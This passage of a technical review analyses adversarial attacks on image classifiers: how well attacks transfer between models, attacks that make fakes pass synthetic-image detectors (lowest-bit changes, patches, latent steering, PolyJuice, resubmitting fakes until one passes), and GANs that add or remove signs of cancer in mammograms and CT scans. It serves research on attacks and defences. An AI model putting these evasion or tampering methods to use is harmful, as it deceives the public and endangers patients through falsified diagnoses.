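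Attacks don't necessarily transfer well between models with the same architecture. With perturbations limited to 4/255, PGD examples that Wang, Zheng and colleagues generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases. Examples generated on the robust model fooled the ordinary one in 5.6% of cases.

The 80% success rate between robust models is for a perturbation budget eight times the one used in training, so it doesn't mean that the defence fails within the range it was trained for. At 4/255, PGD examples transferred between four robust classifiers succeeded only 5.8% of the time on average. OPS had nearly the same success rate (5.9%), which suggests that methods for preventing overfitting add little when the surrogate is already robust.

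Large perturbations made using a robust network can also start to resemble another class (see the section on realism). Neither study included human labels for the perturbed images, so some of the successful transfers at 16/255 may be images whose content has changed.

### Transfer of generated images

RiskyDiff generates images from scratch, so there is no clean version whose errors could be subtracted. Yu and colleagues generated images against ResNet-50 and measured how often three other networks predicted a different class from the intended one. Averaged over the three networks, with the rate on ResNet-50 itself in brackets, the error rates were:

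| Dataset | RiskyDiff | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.9% (78.5%) | 44.5% (77.3%) | 41.7% (44.1%) |
| ImageNet | 40.6% (71.5%) | 31.1% (65.1%) | 7.2% (12.5%) |
| PACS | 37.4% (56.9%) | 13.6% (31.2%) | 13.9% (16.4%) |
| NICO++ | 9.2% (40.2%) | 8.7% (38.6%) | 8.1% (16.5%) |

For every dataset, RiskyDiff transfers best on average, but on NICO++ the attacks barely transfer. With its guidance set close to zero, RiskyDiff's images still had a 6.9% error rate on ResNet-50, so most of its 9.2% error rate on NICO++ may not come from the attack.

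High transfer can also be a bad sign for this kind of attack, because an image that really shows another class will appear to fool every good classifier. The other networks misclassify AdvDiff's CIFAR-100 images at almost the same rate as ResNet-50 does. Without human labels, we can't tell whether these images are difficult for all classifiers or show the wrong class.

Pan and colleagues' results, from August 2026, are easier to interpret because IDATA starts from a photograph and the paper lists clean errors. Their eleven targets include convolutional networks, transformers and networks built from simple fully connected layers. The averages below leave out the surrogate, unlike the paper's own averages for Inception-v3, which include it:

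| Surrogate | Better of two pixel attacks | DiffAttack | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.7% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.6% | 34.6% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B | 55.1% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | 30.9% | 53.1% | 56.6% |

The networks misclassify about 11% of the images without an attack, and these errors count as successes for every attack. Switching IDATA's surrogate from Inception-v3 to Swin-B raises the attack's average success rate by about 27 points, much more than switching from DiffAttack to IDATA does.

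Diffusion-based attacks beat pixel-based ones in every row, but the only pixel-based attacks compared are DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DI-FGSM (listed as DIM) averages 49.6% and PI-FGSM averages 44.7%, both far below OPS. A more recent pixel-based attack could easily beat the diffusion-based ones.

DiffAttack's measured transfer rate depends heavily on how it is tested. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled MobileNet-v2 51.3% of the time in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and 77.1% of the time in Pan and colleagues' paper. That gap is larger than most differences between attacks within either study. The papers may have used different model weights or attack settings.

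IDATA's clearest advantage is against defences that clean the image. When Pan and colleagues placed four such defences in front of the surrogate model, Mixer-B, IDATA's success rate fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points, while DI-FGSM's fell by 50.1. Removing fine noise leaves IDATA's coarser changes mostly intact. Against four adversarially trained networks, the average success rate was 62.8% for IDATA, 61.0% for ACA and 29.5% for DI-FGSM, but Pan and colleagues don't report these networks' error rates on unmodified images.

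### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones, because two networks fooled by the same image may still give different wrong answers. But a targeted attack that does transfer is stronger evidence that the attack worked, because a network rarely picks the attacker's chosen class by accident.

In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, which again use ResNet-50, the averages over all 13 models change unevenly:

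| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| L2T (learned transformations) | 76.4% | 56.6% |
| OPS (transformations) | 91.2% | 37.7% |
| DeCoWA (image warping) | 74.4% | 23.8% |
| BFA (feature loss) | 71.6% | 4.3% |

An attack's untargeted score therefore predicts its targeted score poorly. BFA reached the chosen class only 24.8% of the time even on ResNet-50, the source model, so poor transfer explains only part of its failure. L2T also beat the four transformation attacks designed specifically for targeted use, the best of which averaged 41.3%.

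Targeted generators fall within the same range. M3D, which trains its generator against two classifiers and reduces the disagreement between them, averaged 46.8%, while TTP averaged 29.9%. The targeted tests include no diffusion attack.

Almost every targeted attack scores 0.3% or less against the adversarially trained model, which supports the view that the untargeted scores near 40% are mostly errors the model also makes on clean images. The exception is OPS, which scores 45.2% against this model but only 19.7% against ordinary VGG-16. Adversarially trained models are usually harder to attack than ordinary ones, so this result needs replication. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' stricter test, OPS was again the best targeted attack at 16/255, but it averaged only 11.7% on the three ordinary networks, and PGD never succeeded.

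## Two detection tasks scored by AUC: synthetic images and mammograms

A synthetic-image detector scores how likely each image is to have come from a generative model, so its AUC measures how well it ranks fakes above real images. The task favours the attacker in two ways. First, an image is fake because of its origin, so editing it can't change its true label. (This stretches the usual definition of an adversarial example, since people often can't tell whether an image is fake.) Second, the attacker rarely needs one particular picture. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) describes a high-school student who invented a candidate for the US Congress and got Twitter to verify the candidate's account. The profile picture came from a website that generates faces, and any other convincing face would have worked as well.

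### Attacks on a detector from 2020

Carlini and Farid's main target was a leading detector of the time, a ResNet-50 trained on 720,000 images. Half were real and half came from a single GAN, yet the detector also recognised images from ten other generators. JPEG compression and blurring hardly affected it. The attacks below altered only the fakes:

| Attack | Change | Images | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
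|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit | Computed for each image | Several generators | Full | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| Patch | One for all images | Several generators | Full | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Latent | One for all images | StyleGAN only | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Lowest bit, transferred | Computed for each image | StyleGAN only | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The lowest-bit attack changes colour values by at most one brightness step (1/255). The patch is a visible square of noise covering about 1% of the image. The latent attack uses StyleGAN, which takes separate inputs for broad attributes, such as pose, and fine ones, such as freckles. Carlini and Farid searched for a single fine input that made the detector accept images as real regardless of the broad input. For the transfer attack, they trained a surrogate detector that was smaller and less accurate, with an AUC of 0.85.

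AUC was lower after the patch attack than after the latent attack, but this doesn't show that pixel attacks are stronger than generative ones, because the two attacks used different sets of fakes and the changes they were allowed to make can't be measured on a common scale. The patch and the latent change also had to work on images that weren't used to find them, while the lowest-bit attack could adapt to each image. All four attacks, including the latent one, used gradients.

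The detector was unusually fragile. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an L2 change of 0.02 cut the share of fakes it caught to 50%, and a change of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. Flagging images at random would catch only 5% of fakes at that rate, although the paper calls 50% "chance performance". An ImageNet classifier with the same architecture needed changes more than 16 times as large to reach the 50% level.

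Carlini and Farid noticed that the average perturbation followed JPEG's 8-by-8 compression grid. They suspected that the detector had learned a compression artefact from its training data. If the surrogate learned the same artefact, this would help explain why such tiny changes transferred. The surrogate's fakes came from the same GAN as the target's, so an attacker with "no access" still had useful information about the target's training data.

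### Submitting fakes until one passes

AUC measures how well a detector separates randomly chosen fakes from real images, but an attacker can discard the fakes that get caught. Carlini and Farid point out that if a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who keeps uploading new ones needs ten tries on average to get one through. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten and 90% after 22. The attacker needs only a service that allows repeated attempts, not gradients, a surrogate model or scores.

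With newer generators, the attacker may need fewer tries. Dehdashtian, Morshed and colleagues (2025), in *PolyJuice Makes It Real*, tested two detectors built on CLIP features, UFD and RINE, on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of FLUX, another text-to-image model. Without any attack, UFD missed 59.6% of the fakes on average and RINE 53.7%. At either rate, someone submitting unaltered fakes would need fewer than two tries on average to get one past the detector.

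Those averages partly reflect thresholds that didn't suit the new images. When Dehdashtian and colleagues reset RINE's threshold using images from one version of FLUX, its miss rate on that version's small images fell from 52.4% to 21.8%. A regularly updated detector can do much better. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 generators when the images weren't attacked. But if a detector misses 1% of fakes, an attacker needs only 100 tries on average to get one past it.

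### Pixel attacks on recent detectors

Eddoubi and colleagues ran PGD against seven detectors with a budget of 16/255. With full access, the attack lowered the AUC to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. Transfer from a single surrogate depended on the type of detector. Images crafted against CLIP-based detectors fooled other CLIP-based detectors, but two convolutional detectors kept AUCs of at least 0.93. Attacking six detectors together largely removed this limitation and lowered the AUC of the seventh to between 0.02 and 0.36.

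Eddoubi and colleagues also tested five detectors that other researchers had trained independently, using images made on all seven surrogates:

| Detector | AUC on clean images | AUC under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |

These figures aren't comparable with Carlini and Farid's, because Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real images as well as the fakes. Raising the scores of real images lowers AUC further, but someone who only wants a fake to pass can't alter other people's photographs. They also define "attack success rate" as the relative fall in AUC, not as a share of images, so DDA's rate is 63%. If the attack had reduced DDA to guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, the rate would have been 46%.

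Other detectors pass an image through a diffusion model and measure how well the model reproduces it, since diffusion models tend to reproduce generated images more faithfully than real ones. They are still vulnerable to an attacker with full access. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of three such detectors to nearly 0%.

### A trained network compared with pixel attacks

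Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, compared both kinds of attack on the same four detectors. Their generator network, Tricker, learns from 4,000 fakes to make small edits that fool one detector. The pixel attacks were MIG and a later variant, MuMoDIG, both with a budget of 16/255. The shares of fakes that the detectors still caught, at a fixed threshold, were:

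| Setting | No attack | MIG | MuMoDIG | Tricker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector used to make the attack | 90.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Other detectors | 90.4% | 45.8% | 51.1% | 68.0% |
| Other detectors, after JPEG compression | 55.1% | 46.4% | 45.8% | 54.8% |

With full access, all three attacks succeeded almost completely, but the pixel attacks transferred better. In the realistic setting in the last row, compression alone lowered the detection rate to 55.1%, and Tricker lowered it only another 0.3 points. Compression also weakened Tricker against the detector it was trained on, which then caught 32.2% of Tricker's images, compared with 0.5% of MIG's.

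Averages hide large differences between pairs of detectors. Tricker trained on RINE left a detector called GramNet catching 6.2% of fakes, but Tricker trained on GramNet left RINE catching 96.4%. (Both figures are for images from generators that Tricker hadn't trained on.)

Tricker's images were closer to the originals on average, with an LPIPS of 0.04, compared with 0.19 for MIG and 0.15 for MuMoDIG, but the pixel attacks made smaller changes against GramNet. They might also have made smaller changes against the other detectors with a smaller budget, since they succeeded so easily at 16/255. Tricker's clearer advantage is speed. Its total time, including training, fell below MIG's after 608 to 7,956 images, depending on the detector.

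### Steering the generator

An attacker who makes the fake images can also interfere during generation. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) changed only a diffusion model's starting noise. The detectors had initially identified the images from all 1,000 prompts as fake, but optimising the noise consistently made such images pass as real.

PolyJuice, an attack by Dehdashtian and colleagues, needs only the detector's labels. It compares the latents of fakes that the detector caught with those of fakes it missed, finds the direction that best separates them, and pushes every new image in that direction during generation. This raised the average miss rate from 59.6% to 89.4% for UFD and from 53.7% to 91.7% for RINE. The same direction works for any prompt, but finding it takes 20,000 caught fakes and 20,000 missed ones. If a detector misses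 only 12.8% of fakes, as UFD did for small Stable Diffusion images, collecting 20,000 misses takes about 156,000 submissions.

TIGA, the attack of Du, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TIGA*, adjusts a diffusion model's latent at each step, using three surrogates and the target's scores. On generated faces, it fooled all four of its target detectors every time. Du and colleagues then gave the images to five detectors that had played no part in the attack. When the target was a vision transformer, the shares of fakes that these detectors judged to be real were:

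| Unseen detector | No attack | PGD | R²BA | TIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| DIRE | 90.6% | 83.4% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Uni | 21.3% | 5.6% | 20.9% | 68.4% |
| Effort | 22.1% | 0% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| PGC | 4.3% | 0% | 9.3% | 49.1% |

The first two detectors missed most of the fakes even without an attack, so only the last three rows are informative. In those rows, PGD made the fakes easier to detect, presumably because the detectors picked up the noise it added.

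PGD had only one surrogate and no queries, so TIGA's lead over it is weak evidence that TIGA is the better attack. R²BA, which searches over blur, compression and similar edits, is a fairer comparison because both attacks could make about 1,000 queries per image, but TIGA also had its surrogates. TIGA's percentages are consistent with a sample of 212 images and the clean-image percentages with a sample of 700, so the columns may not cover the same faces. TIGA's success also depended on the target. When the target was an EfficientNet, PGC accepted only 22.2% of TIGA's images.

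Some attackers may not need a specialised method. In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (2024), Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues fooled a detector without querying it, by using a modified generator to add lipstick to a face. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026), asking commercial image generators to refine existing fakes reduced two deepfake detectors' detection rates to zero in many configurations.

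### GANs that add or remove signs of cancer

An attack on a medical image can change what the image shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to find breast cancer in mammograms and two GANs to alter the images. One GAN removes cancerous-looking tissue from mammograms of patients with cancer, and the other adds it to mammograms of patients without cancer.

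The classifier's AUC was 0.82 on 438 real test images and 0.94 on the altered versions. An attack that raises AUC sounds like a failure, but Zhou and colleagues had flipped the labels, so an image with added tissue counted as positive. Let h be the score of a random altered image from a healthy patient, and c the score of one from a patient with cancer. Then

AUC with flipped labels = P(h > c) + ½ P(h = c) = 0.94

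AUC with original labels = P(c > h) + ½ P(h = c) = 1 − 0.94 = 0.06

The attack therefore lowered the AUC, measured against the patients' actual condition, from 0.82 to 0.06, an almost complete reversal. If the alterations had not changed any scores, the AUC with flipped labels would have been 0.18.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how many of the initially correct answers changed at a threshold of 0.5:

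| Alteration | Initially correct | Changed by the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 | 42 | 95.5% |
| Cancer added | 319 | 209 | 65.5% |
| Both | 363 | 251 | 69.1% |

The overall rate mostly reflects the healthy patients, who make up 319 of the 363 cases. Removal may have been easier partly because the classifier was already biased towards "healthy", missing 30 of the 74 real cancers.

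The study repeated the test at a lower resolution, where the AUC with flipped labels was only 0.79. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high-resolution images are more likely to fool the classifier. But the success rate at low resolution was 240 out of 346 (69.4%), practically the same as at high resolution. The higher resolution reversed the ranking more thoroughly but changed about the same share of the initially correct answers.

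The GANs used the classifier only indirectly. Each discriminator started from the trained classifier's weights, to speed up training according to Zhou and colleagues. The generator's loss rewarded images that fooled the discriminator and stayed close to the original. It had no term for the classifier's diagnosis, so the generator was not directly trained to cause a wrong diagnosis. However, a discriminator that starts as a near copy of the classifier may stay sensitive to the same details, and the generator could learn to exploit them.

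### Whether radiologists noticed

Five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 high-resolution images, half of them altered, and said whether each was real. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and judged another 440. The shares they identified correctly were:

| Radiologist | Altered, before training | Real, before training | Altered, after training | Real, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
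| 1 | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Before training, the radiologists each spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Radiologist 2 spotted more of them than radiologist 3, but also failed to recognise about a third of the real images as real. Zhou and colleagues say the training showed promise, but average accuracy over all images was 64% both before and after. Radiologist 3 clearly improved, while radiologist 5 got worse.

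Diffusion models may make the task harder still. In *MAM-E*, a radiologist with 30 years of experience rated real and diffusion-generated mammograms and distinguished them with an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The generated mammograms were whole synthetic images, and the test had only one reader.

### Whether the classifier was wrong

The radiologists in Zhou and colleagues' study judged whether the images were real but didn't diagnose them. This leaves open whether the 251 changed answers were mistakes about the images. Take a healthy patient whose mammogram now contains added tissue:

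| What radiologists would see in the altered image | Classifier's answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Cancer | The classifier read the image correctly, but the image is false |
| No cancer | Cancer | An adversarial example |
| Cancer | No cancer | The classifier missed what the image shows, but is right about the patient |
| No cancer | No cancer | The attack failed |

Zhou and colleagues count the top two rows together as successes. If most cases belong in the top row, the classifier was wrong about the patients only because the attack had changed the evidence in their images. The AUC of 0.94 fits this interpretation, since the classifier separated the altered images by their apparent content better than it had separated the real ones. But the AUC would also fit if the GAN had learned subtle patterns that affect the classifier but not radiologists. To settle the question,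 radiologists would have to diagnose the altered images without knowing about the attack.

*CT-GAN* (2019), which describes a similar attack on lung scans, did measure diagnoses. Three radiologists read 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had cancer added, and judged patients healthy in 94% of the cases where cancer had been removed from the scan. A screening model misdiagnosed every altered case. The model therefore agreed with the radiologists on nearly all the altered scans, so by the usual definition those scans were not adversarial examples. The result may not apply to mammograms, where the GANs and the images were different.

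The distinction affects which defence would help. Adversarial training can teach a classifier to ignore noise that radiologists would also ignore, but a classifier that ignored convincing fake tumours would miss real ones too. To defend against convincing alterations, a hospital has to protect its image files or detect the tampering. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a set of 8,577 lung scans in which GANs and diffusion models had added or removed nodules. Detectors trained on these scans could identify the altered ones and locate the changes, and they kept some of this ability when the test scans differed from the training scans.
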